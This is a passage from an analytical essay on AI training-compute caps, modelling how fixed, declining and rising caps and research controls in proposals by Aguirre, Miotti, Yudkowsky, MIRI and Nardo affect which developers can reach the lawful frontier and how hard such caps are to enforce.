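A training run at the cap takes a tenth of the $1 billion developer's budget at the start and less than a hundredth by year seven. Spending more cannot make the run larger, so a developer at the cap can only get ahead through its methods, data or staff's skill. Aguirre expects such companies to put their resources into making models of the permitted size better, more diverse and more specialised.

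A rich company can still buy some of this advantage, for instance by making more attempts. On day one, $1 billion pays for ten cap-level runs, and the developer can release the best model. The accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow this. If a developer trains several models and discards most of them on the basis of human judgement, the discarded runs do not count towards the total of the one it keeps.

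Extra attempts could help considerably. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles within a company. If luck alone caused that gap, and efficiency followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of ten attempts would on average be about nine times as efficient as a typical one. Luck is surely only part of the cause, since companies build models for different purposes, so nine is too high. But even a factor of two or three would matter among developers with equal compute.

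A limit on FLOP also leaves data uncapped. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) describes the same access and performance effects for data that Pilz and colleagues later described for compute. A company with exclusive data would keep an advantage at the cap, but its rivals would need less and less data to match its models from the previous year.

### When a private efficiency lead keeps the field unequal

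If the $1 billion developer in the running example has a private efficiency lead of 3, the $10 million developer starts 30-fold behind day-one capability and needs 2.4 years (ln 30 / ln 4.2) to reach it, up from 1.6. It can still afford a cap-level run after 6.8 years, but that run would give it only a third of the leader's effective compute.

A lead from secret methods can last even if every method eventually leaks. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and rivals learn each method d years late, the leader stays ahead by a factor of a^d. A one-year delay gives the leader a threefold advantage when efficiency triples each year and a sixfold advantage when it grows sixfold, so secrecy is more valuable when progress is faster.

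The outcome is worse for newcomers if the leader also improves its efficiency faster than they do. While a follower is below the cap, cheaper chips help it close the gap, provided that 1.4 times its own yearly efficiency gain exceeds the leader's. Against a leader that improves threefold a year, it needs a gain of more than 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. A follower that improves 2.5-fold a year reaches the cap after 6.8 years with 29% of the leader's effective compute, up from 10% at the start. After that, cheaper chips no longer help it catch up, and its effective compute relative to the leader's falls by a sixth every year. A fixed cap therefore makes developers more equal only if methods spread about as fast as the leader invents them.

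### Evidence from fixed legal thresholds

With no real cap to study, the nearest evidence comes from reporting thresholds, which are also fixed numbers of FLOP. The number of models above such a line gives a rough idea of how many runs of that size developers can pay for. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. It forecasts the totals for the end of 2028:

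| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, 90% interval | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 103 to 306 | 1.4- to 1.9-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 2.3- to 3.2-fold |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Most of these growth rates exceed the 40% a year that cheaper chips alone would bring under the earlier assumption about budgets, and rising budgets are the obvious explanation. If the $10 million developer raised its budget by half every year, it could afford a cap-level run after 3.1 years instead of 6.8. But a cap might weaken the incentive to spend more, so counts under a cap could grow more slowly than forecast.

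If the threshold instead moves with the frontier, staying at a tenth of the largest training run to date, the median forecast is only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Most models above a fixed threshold are therefore well behind the frontier in compute. A fixed cap, however, would stop the largest runs from growing, so developers that reached it would match the leaders in training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counts models rather than developers, though, and one developer may account for several.

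So far the number above 10²⁶ has grown slowly. There were none in mid-2024, two by April 2025 and, according to Mondaq, a handful by mid-2026. If a handful means five, the number would have to grow 2.4-fold every year until the end of 2028 to reach even the low end of the forecast. That is possible, but the high end now looks unlikely.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as American regulators approve aircraft and drugs, made an earlier and steeper projection. It used 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold and estimated that training a model with the capability implied by that threshold cost over $150 million in 2024. It projected that this cost would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030.

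The projection is consistent with the trends it cites. The compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months and FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, which together cut the price of that performance to a quarter each year. At that rate $150 million becomes $1 million after 3.6 years, in early 2028, and $100,000 after 5.3 years, in late 2029. But these prices are for a fixed level of performance. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still cost about $43 million on the first date and $24 million on the second. *Certified Safe* is therefore wrong to warn that a regulator would have to raise the threshold to avoid regulating anyone with a few chips. Developers with so few chips would be regulated only if the regulator lowered the threshold to match the falling compute needed for a given capability.

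Events since 2024 suggest that the price of a capability has fallen at least as fast as projected. DeepSeek-V3 took a tenth as many chip-hours to train as Llama 3.1, which supports this, but both models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, and in 2024 there was no model above that threshold whose capability one could specify. The price should have fallen to $1 million in 2026 if the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, as in Scher's median, or should do so in 2029 if it only halves each year. A firmer test would need the full training cost of a model that matches the first ones above 10²⁶ FLOP, but leading developers rarely publish their training costs.

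*Certified Safe* also projected that the largest runs would cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, which would leave few firms at the frontier. A fixed cap removes that barrier because the largest lawful run gets cheaper every year.

### What Miotti and Aguirre propose

The two best-known proposals for a compute cap each name a single number, but neither makes it permanent. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommends a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Only one organisation could exceed it, a proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would do all research on the most powerful systems in a secure facility. MAGIC would also set the cap and update it, which Miotti says will be necessary because new algorithms make systems more powerful at a given level of compute. If the updates are meant to offset better algorithms, they have to lower the cap. Miotti wants member states to meet at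 least once a year to discuss changes.

At the running example's prices, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 million, so all three developers could afford it from the start. Only MAGIC could train models at the frontier. Miotti also proposes a lower "danger threshold", above which a company must first convince a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. The cost of making that case would not fall as chips get cheaper. If it used up $5 million of the $10 million developer's budget, that developer's wait for a run at the running example's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from 6.8 to 8.9 years.

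In his 2023 essay, Aguirre calls for an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation used to train a neural network. He treats 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, as the point beyond which systems might surpass people in general, although his sample plan leaves the number open. An international agency could still lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it given very strong guarantees of safety. Aguirre notes that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition had been falling 2.5-fold a year, and that if the same held for general-purpose systems, a computation limit would not be useful for very long.

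By 2025 he favored a much higher cap. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his later essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets it at 10²⁷ FLOP, "adjustable as appropriate", and adds a limit on how fast models may run. He chose a number larger than the training compute of any system at the time. A high fixed cap lets richer developers get further ahead, and stay ahead for longer, than a low one does. At the example's prices, a run at this cap costs $1 billion, so only the richest developer could afford it at the start. The $100 million developer would wait 6.8 years and the $10 million developer 13.7 years.

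The 2025 version also makes catching up harder. Keep the Future Human counts the training of the larger model that produced a distilled model's data as part of the distilled model's total. A newcomer that trained its model on the output of a cap-level model would therefore exceed the cap. Newcomers would lose the quickest way to catch up with the best lawful models, and would have to rely on slower gains in efficiency or learn from smaller models.

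### Wider access and the spread of dangerous capability

People who worry about concentrated power have reason to like a fixed cap. Aguirre lists the concentration of economic, social and political power in a few private companies among the risks of advanced AI, and Miotti objects to letting a small number of companies make consequential decisions without democratic oversight. A fixed cap would weaken one source of this power, because the richest company couldn't buy its way past the limit and more rivals would reach it each year. Aguirre expects only a modest effect, because the largest firms would still have more capital, more talent and a stronger market position. The evidence on private leads and repeated attempts supports his caution.

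The objection is that a capability dangerous in the hands of one developer becomes harder to control when many have it. A fixed cap is a weak defence against this, because it holds back only the developers that are rich enough to reach it. The running example shows when a capability first appears and when the $10 million developer gets it, depending on how much effective compute it requires:

| Effective compute needed (best permitted on day one = 1) | First developer, no cap | First developer, fixed cap | $10 million developer, with or without the cap |
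|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | day one | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 1.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 6.4 years |

The cap delays the first appearance of each capability by two to three years. It does not delay the $10 million developer, because that developer stays below the cap throughout. Without a cap, the $10 million developer always reaches a capability 3.2 years after the first developer does. Under a fixed cap, this gap shrinks to about 13 months, then seven months, then seven weeks.

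Supporters and critics can both cite that shorter interval. It prevents any company from holding a powerful capability alone for long, which matters to people who fear a monopoly, but it also gives governments less time to study a dangerous capability while only a few companies have it. More competitors are welcome when a capability mainly brings profit, but when it helps people make biological weapons, every additional developer is another place where safeguards can fail. The two-year delay at the frontier is useful only if governments use it to prepare before anyone has the capability.

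The table probably makes the cap look worse for safety than it would be. It assumes that the $10 million developer improves at the same rate whether or not the leaders slow down. In practice, followers learn from the leaders, so slowing the leaders would also slow the followers somewhat. The cap might also slow algorithmic progress for everyone.

A capability can also spread without anyone repeating the training run. If one developer at the cap publishes its model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can use and modify the model, and Aguirre warns that they can probably remove its safeguards. He argues that this would require strict limits on what companies may release, which a training cap does not provide. He considers the risks of permitted systems manageable as long as they remain comparable to the most advanced systems when he wrote. Under a fixed cap they would not, because even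 at the 2.5-fold yearly gain he cites, the best permitted model would have about six times as much effective compute after two years.

A fixed cap also gets harder to enforce as more developers can reach it. Regulators have to watch everyone who could exceed the cap, and *Certified Safe* points out that scrutiny becomes less reliable as the number of firms grows. Aguirre calculates that a top consumer graphics card from 2023 would need about 1,000 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A thousand such cards could do it in one year if someone managed to link them efficiently. After 6.8 years of hardware gains at the example's rate, a hundred cards, each at the same price, could do it in the same time.

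## A cap lowered to cancel efficiency gains: when it freezes the set of leaders

Under a fixed cap, the best legal model improves every year, which is a serious defect for anyone who wants a cap because they fear the next generation of models. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a remedy in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine. He asked governments to shut down all large training runs and the computer clusters behind them, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower that cap over the years to compensate for more efficient training. He did not specify a starting level or a formula for lowering the cap. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology, and said he would drop even that if it complicated matters.

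Whether a declining cap freezes the set of leaders depends on who knows the best methods and on what happens to older models. People often claim that it does, because nobody is allowed to build anything better than what the leaders already have. But if every developer has the same methods and no pre-cap model exceeds the cap, newcomers reach a declining cap sooner than a fixed one.

### What a declining cap holds constant

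Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and the regulator lowers the cap by the same factor. With h again for the yearly gain in hardware price-performance and P₀ for the price of a cap-level run on day one:

K(t) = K₀ / a^t

largest permitted effective compute = K(t) × a^t = K₀

price of a cap-level run = P₀ / (h × a)^t

Under this declining cap, better methods only offset the smaller runs, so the best new model in year five is no more capable than the best one on day one. Because a run at the cap reaches day-one capability, its price follows the same formula as the price of day-one capability under a fixed cap.

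The table below compares the two schedules in the running example, where a = 3 and h = 1.4. The last two columns give the $10 million developer's effective compute as a share of that of a developer at the cap.

| Years | Declining cap (FLOP) | Price of a run at the declining cap | Price of a run at the fixed cap | Share, declining cap | Share, fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | $100 million | 10% | 10% |
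| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $24 million | $71 million | 42% | 14% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $5.7 million | $51 million | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.3 million | $36 million | 100% | 27% |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | $77,000 | $19 million | 100% | 54% |

The $10 million developer can afford a cap-level run after 1.6 years, instead of 6.8 under the fixed cap. Under the earlier assumption about the number of developers at each budget, the number at the cap grows 4.2-fold a year instead of by 40%. So with shared methods, the claim of a freeze is right about capability, which stays at its initial level, but wrong about membership, because more and more developers reach that level.

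The newcomer needs 1.6 years to match day-one capability under either schedule, so a declining cap gains it nothing in absolute terms. Under a fixed cap, however, the leaders would by then have 5.8 times as much effective compute. A declining cap therefore suits a regulator who considers day-one capability acceptable in anyone's hands and fears only greater capability. It doesn't help someone who already worries about day-one capability, because the compute needed to reach that level falls just as fast as under a fixed cap.

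### When the leaders stay ahead anyway

The leaders keep their position most securely if a treaty lets pre-cap models stay in use. Suppose the $1 billion developer finished training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP the week before the cap began. Better methods would eventually let new models surpass it under a fixed cap, but under an accurately lowered cap, no new model could have more than a tenth of the older model's effective compute, however much its developer spent. Even if hundreds of companies trained models at the cap, the owner of the older model would lead them all until it published the model, had it stolen or had to withdraw it.

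This could well happen under the draft by Scher and colleagues. They count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than the 10²⁴ FLOP they would allow, and their draft lets people keep using them. They had little choice about many of these, because the developers had already published the parameters, which nobody can recall. Newcomers can use the published models as freely as anyone else, which softens the freeze, so only the owners of closed models keep a lasting lead.

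A private efficiency lead has a similar effect if the regulator lowers the cap to match the leader's own methods. Suppose the leader's methods stay three times as efficient as the newcomer's. After 1.6 years the cap is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the newcomer can now pay for a run of that size with its $10 million. The leader gets day-one capability from such a run, while the newcomer gets a third of the effective compute. To match the leader, the newcomer would need 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $30 million and be illegal even if an investor offered the money. Under a fixed cap the newcomer would match day-one capability after 2.4 years, but under this one it never does unless the leader's methods leak.

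The regulator could instead lower the cap to match efficiency gains in published methods. The newcomer would then reach day-one capability, but the leader would reach three times that level. The ratio between them is the same either way, so the regulator decides only which of the two ends up at the intended level. For someone who mainly fears a dangerous model, the obvious choice is to match the leader's gains, but that keeps the newcomer permanently below the intended level.

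If the private lead grows, the newcomer does worse still. Suppose a newcomer starts level with the leader but improves its methods 2.5-fold a year, while the leader improves threefold and the cap is therefore cut by a factor of three. The effective compute of the newcomer's best lawful model falls by a sixth every year, and after three years it is 58% of its starting level. Under a fixed cap, the newcomer would fall behind the leader at the same rate, but its models would keep improving. The size of such leads at the frontier is uncertain.

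Smaller runs may also gain less from new methods, which matters more under a declining cap than a fixed one because everyone is forced into ever smaller runs. Suppose the regulator measures a threefold yearly gain on large runs, perhaps because those are the best documented, and lowers the cap to match, but the same methods yield only a twofold gain at the size still permitted. Permitted effective compute then falls by a third every year. When the $10 million developer can afford a cap-level run, after 1.6 years, that run gives it only 52% of day-one capability. The incumbents that trained at the cap on day one then own models that nobody may build again, even though no model ever exceeded the cap in force when it was trained. This route to a freeze is more likely if the next methods favour large runs, as the transformer did.

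### Errors in the estimate of efficiency

All of this assumes that the regulator knows a. If it lowers the cap by an assumed factor while efficiency really grows by another, permitted effective compute changes every year by the true factor divided by the assumed one:

| Assumed yearly gain | True yearly gain | Permitted effective compute after 1 year (day one = 1) | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
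| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 37 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The 60 is the top of the range of published estimates, 3 to 60, that Barnett (2026) cites in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The error is unlikely to stay that large for three years, because a regulator would surely notice models improving twentyfold. But the first row is no safer a guess than the second, and if the regulator assumes 3 when the true figure is 10, a declining cap behaves like a fixed cap under which efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year.

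Overestimating efficiency gains also shuts newcomers out, though less obviously. If the cap falls tenfold a year and efficiency only triples, a cap-level run gets 14 times cheaper annually, and the $10 million developer can afford one after ten or eleven months. By then the run yields about 35% of day-one capability. Access to the cap is very equal but of little value, while incumbents still have their day-one models. A regulator cautious about capability will prefer to err in this direction, which tends to protect incumbents.

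Measuring efficiency late does less damage than lowering the cap at the wrong rate, because the error does not compound. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, a regulator that measures it correctly but d years late permits a^d times the intended effective compute. With a threefold annual gain and a one-year delay, the permitted effective compute is three times the intended level every year. The regulator can offset this by starting with a lower cap.

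Sudden jumps in efficiency are harder to offset. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and they worry that the next such invention could arrive with little warning. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 352-fold for a large run in 2023. Researchers still disagree this much about an architecture they have studied since 2017, so a regulator and developers are unlikely to agree quickly on how much compute a new one saves.

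Under a declining cap, the developers who know most about efficiency gains also have the most reason to hide or understate them, because a company that demonstrates a better method lowers the limit for everyone, itself included. Developers would probably publish less, and private leads would then grow, which is one of the conditions for a freeze. A regulator can counter this only by inspecting the code itself.

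### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a cap that officials may lower is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it. Those two countries form the initial Executive Council, whose decisions require consensus, and below it a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general does the inspecting and measuring. The rules depend on the size of the run:

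| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Lawful with advance approval, approved methods only, and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

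For a run in the monitored band, the developer submits its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's whitelist. The body can request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. To make evasion hard, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must move into a declared facility within 120 days, and inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards. As a last resort, states could use sabotage or military force against anyone who works on superintelligence in breach of the agreement.

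All three developers in the running example could afford a run at this cap, but a newcomer also needs permission from two rival governments. It has to use a monitored facility, because 16 H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general may change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each member has a veto. Scher and colleagues present this consensus rule as a protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. But it also lets either the United States or China block a lasting reduction, in which case the cap returns to its previous level and stays fixed. In our terms, the draft sets a low fixed cap with a discretionary power to lower it, rather than a cap that follows the formula K₀ / A(t).

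It does solve part of the measurement problem. The technical body would see the code of every monitored run and could test the resulting models to decide whether the thresholds need revising. This is much better evidence than a regulator could get from published benchmarks. But monitored runs may use only approved techniques, so the tests would show how capable a model those techniques produce with a given number of FLOP. They would not detect any techniques a secret project had invented.

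### Why 10²⁴, and the objections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of thresholds. Its researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it might be too late to contain it. They say that neither they nor anyone else knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. They think existing models already seem close to some dangerous abilities, so they chose a limit well below the frontier, and they call it a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the methods of the day. Leaving runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored is a further gamble that illicit research won't make those runs dangerous.

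They also wanted a margin for progress during the one to two years they imagined would pass before the agreement took effect. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years equals one of 9 × 10²⁴ with the original methods. That is more than twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which they describe as near the frontier at about 4 × 10²⁴. With a 16-fold yearly gain, the median in Scher's own later estimate, it equals 2.6 × 10²⁶, more than almost any model had used by 2026. The uncertainty about efficiency gains that makes a declining cap hard to set therefore also makes it hard to know whether new models would still fall short of the old frontier when the agreement began.

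Readers objected from both sides when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its reasoning on the forum LessWrong. One noted that the limit is far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law, so policymakers may not take it seriously, and suspected that legislators had chosen the higher numbers because they were politically feasible. A MIRI researcher agreed and replied that the post was meant to supply the safety analysis. That reply is fair, but the analysis supports caution in general and gives only weak reasons to choose 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. The researchers themselves say they aren't tied to the number.

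Another reader asked what happens if someone could build a superintelligence with only 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 27 hours. The reader argued that nobody could enforce a cap that low, so a sensible plan should not depend on enforcing one. This objection applies to any cap that keeps falling.

### How low a cap can go

A cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls threefold a year reaches 10²² after ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years. It takes two years if the cap falls tenfold a year, and just over one if it falls 60-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose 10²² as the line for monitoring because hobbyists and ordinary users are unlikely to cross it by accident. It also wants thresholds to avoid computing unrelated to AI. A ban at 10²² would begin to catch people who never meant to train anything powerful. By then, a run large enough to be banned would cost around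 $2,400 at the running example's prices.

Enforcement gets difficult well before that. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored on the theory that two years is an impractically long time to wait for a forbidden model. As the cap falls, the wait shrinks:

| Years | Cap, falling threefold a year (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Number of H100s that would still need two years |
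|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | less than 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | less than 1 |

To maintain its initial level of protection, the treaty would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters it monitors by two-thirds each year, reaching single chips by the third year. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that even the starting threshold of 16 chips is probably not reliable.

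Barnett describes the same process as one way governments could lose the option of restraint. Once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the threshold has to come down. As the compute required falls further, small unmonitored clusters become enough, and if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, control through compute would practically end. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, unlike some other threats on his list, because people cannot unlearn a method. Distributed training, in which several small clusters work on one model over the internet, would make the problem arrive sooner. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or have internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though he expects a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

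Barnett's trigger for lowering the cap differs from Yudkowsky's. A regulator who wants to hold capability constant has to lower the cap from the first day. One who only wants to prevent dangerous models can wait until someone could train such a model within the cap, so a lower starting cap allows a longer wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with day-one methods. A cap of 10²⁴ could stay unchanged for 6.3 years if efficiency tripled annually, for three years if it grew tenfold and for 1.7 years if it grew 60-fold. In the meantime it would act as a fixed cap. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would actually take, so nobody knows when that period would end, and Barnett therefore recommends acting early.

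### Stopping the research instead

If better methods force the cap down, a government can try to stop people from developing them. Scher and colleagues propose this, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that without such restrictions, ordinary progress would gradually make the threshold ineffective, a sudden invention could do so without warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need too little compute for the threshold to apply.

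The draft would restrict better training methods for general-purpose models, decentralised training that works outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would classify restricted work as either controlled or prohibited. It would monitor controlled work, and nobody could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Verification would rely on interviews with researchers, checks on who employs them, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and protection for whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because the relevant group is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the number of people critical to frontier models is in the hundreds.

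Successful controls keep A(t) near 1, so the declining cap, K₀ / A(t), stays near K₀ and the regulator hardly has to lower it. This avoids both the errors in estimating efficiency and the cap's fall towards 10²².

Research controls also make the cap harder for poorer developers to reach, whereas lowering the cap makes it easier. If efficiency stops improving, a cap-level run in the running example gets cheaper only as chips do, and the developer with $10 million again waits 6.8 years instead of 1.6. If the controls on chip research work too, and the price of a FLOP stops falling, that developer never reaches the cap on a constant budget. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP with complete research controls would therefore come much closer to freezing the set of leaders than a declining cap does. At MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, a run costs so little that this hardly matters, but a government that copied the research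 controls and kept a higher cap would protect the richest developers almost completely.

Private methods raise a related problem at any cap. MIRI would let monitored runs use algorithms that existed before the agreement and treat later ones as violations. The technical body sees each developer's code but has to protect commercial secrets, so a company that had secretly invented a better method before the agreement could presumably keep using it once the body approved it. A newcomer that tried to develop the same method independently would be doing restricted research. The company's lead would then last as long as the treaty, unless the body published its list of approved algorithms in enough detail for others to use them.

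The main practical doubt is whether anyone could verify the controls. Even a state with no classified research programme would struggle to prove that it had none. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, because it would need many specialists and chips. They are less confident that agencies would notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may be as unwilling to open classified research programmes to foreign inspectors as they would be to open military data centres.

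Critics also fear that interviews, employment checks and central control of computing would serve authoritarian governments. The drafters accept that a state could abuse these powers but argue that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument depends on superintelligence being near. A reader who thinks it is far off has little reason to accept surveillance now to prevent a remote danger.

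Even imperfect controls would be useful. If they cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a cap lowered to match would take 11.4 years instead of 4.2 to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also warns they would be far less effective once AI systems can carry out the research themselves, because a government would then have to monitor the use of every model capable of replacing scientists, rather than interview a few thousand people.

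## A cap that rises on a schedule: when it favours early movers

A cap that keeps falling eventually restricts training runs that a hobbyist could do at home. A government can avoid this by letting the cap rise by a set percentage each year, which slows the growth of training runs without stopping it. A rising cap favours early movers, as critics commonly object, if it rises faster than the amount of compute developers can afford. Early movers can then move up with the limit while everyone else chases it. If the cap rises more slowly, newcomers catch up with it, though later than they would with a fixed cap.

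### The break-even rate

Write g for the factor by which the cap grows each year, h again for the yearly gain in hardware price-performance, and b for the factor by which a developer's budget grows. Then:

price of a cap-level run = P₀ × (g / h)^t

budget ÷ price of a cap-level run grows by a factor of b × h / g each year

break-even rate: g = b × h

A developer gains on a cap that grows more slowly than b × h and falls behind one that grows faster. As under a fixed cap, algorithmic efficiency has no effect on who can afford a cap-level run.

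In the running example, budgets are constant, so b = 1 and the break-even rate is 1.4. The third column below again assumes ten times as many developers for each tenfold drop in budget.

| Yearly growth of the cap | Price of a cap-level run, yearly change | Developers that can afford one, yearly change | $10 million developer reaches the cap | $1 billion developer can no longer afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
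| None (fixed cap) | −29% | +40% | after 6.8 years | never |
| 1.2 times | −14% | +17% | after 15 years | never |
| 1.4 times | 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 1.58 times | +13% | −11% | never | after 19 years |
| 3 times | +114% | −53% | never | after 3 years |

If the cap rises by a factor of 1.58 a year, the $100 million developer, which can only just afford a cap-level run on day one, immediately becomes unable to afford one. For about 19 years after that, the $1 billion developer is the only one of the three that can. If the cap triples every year, even the $1 billion developer can't afford a cap-level run after three years, and from then on the cap doesn't limit any of them.

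The early mover does better under these faster schedules than under a fixed cap, but never better than with no cap. If the cap grows 1.58-fold a year, the $1 billion developer's lead in effective compute over the $10 million developer widens from tenfold on day one to 18-fold after five years and 100-fold after 19 years, which is what it would be without a cap. If the cap triples every year, the lead reaches 100-fold in three years.

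The $10 million developer matches day-one capability after 1.6 years, as it does without a cap, but takes longer to match later models. If the cap grows 1.58-fold a year, the developer needs 2.4 years to match the model the leader trains in year ten and 3.2 years to match the one from year 19.

The break-even rate is higher when budgets grow than when they stay constant. A developer that raises its budget by 13% a year keeps pace with a cap that grows 1.58-fold a year. If the $10 million developer raised its budget by 50% a year, it would reach that cap after about eight years, compared with 3.1 years under a fixed cap. Epoch AI argues that better algorithms tend to increase spending because they make large runs more rewarding, and notes that investment in AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while training became more efficient. As a precedent for saturation, it cites computing infrastructure,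 which grew to about 1% of American GDP by 2000, then declined as a share once most people who wanted a computer had one.

A cap weakens this incentive for the developers it binds, but access depends on the budgets of developers just below the limit, who still have a reason to spend more.

### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), the best-known proposal for a rising limit, calls on humanity to keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOMs a year from 2020 until 2050. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so this rate means growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Nardo modelled the target on the climate movement's 2°C target, which people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies, so the post deliberately proposes no particular law.

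*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* raises the limit every year, from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 to 10²⁵ in 2027, 10²⁶ in 2032, 10²⁷ in 2037 and about 4 × 10²⁹ in 2050. The largest training runs had been growing by about 0.5 OOMs (3.2-fold) a year, while 0.2 was the rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom. GPT-4, which Nardo puts at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have been allowed until March 2029. Nardo saw this delay as a benefit, arguing that an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT and gains little from faster progress. The schedule starts from 2022 so that nobody gains by delaying negotiations, though some readers objected to a limit below the compute used for existing models.

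Nardo also compared the target with hardware trends and concluded that 58% a year is faster than chips improve, which puts it above the break-even rate in the running example. One reader estimated that access to compute improves by only 15 to 20% a year. If that were right, the price of a cap-level run would rise by about a third each year, and the $1 billion developer would drop out after seven or eight years instead of 19.

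The result could be different if regulators counted compute as Nardo suggests. He would measure a model's "effective training footprint", which includes the compute used for any earlier model it builds on. If a major algorithmic innovation halves the compute needed for a given score, the footprint of models that use it doubles. If this rule applied to every efficiency gain, the target would become a limit on effective compute, with a break-even rate of 1.4 × 3, or 4.2. The limit in plain FLOP would then fall by 47% a year, and the $10 million developer could afford a run at the limit after 2.4 years. Nardo's wording covers only major innovations, so the real effect would lie between this result and the one without the adjustment.

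### What the largest runs were expected to cost

If a cap rises about as fast as the largest runs would have grown anyway, it changes little, and projections for a world without a cap give a fair idea of who could keep up. Scharre (2024) made such projections in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He started from an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's final training run. The compute in the largest runs was doubling every seven months and compute per dollar every 2.1 years, so the cost of the largest run was doubling every 9.7 months. In a second projection, he assumed that costs grow more slowly as they get larger, and lengthened the doubling time by an arbitrary 1.5 months each year.

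The last row of this table is a calculation for comparison. It assumes that 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million in 2024 and applies the running example's hardware gains to Nardo's limits, counted in plain FLOP.

| Cost of one run | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, steady growth | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| Scharre, slowing growth | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
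| At Nardo's limit | $2.5 million | $3.6 million | $5.3 million | $7.7 million | $11 million |

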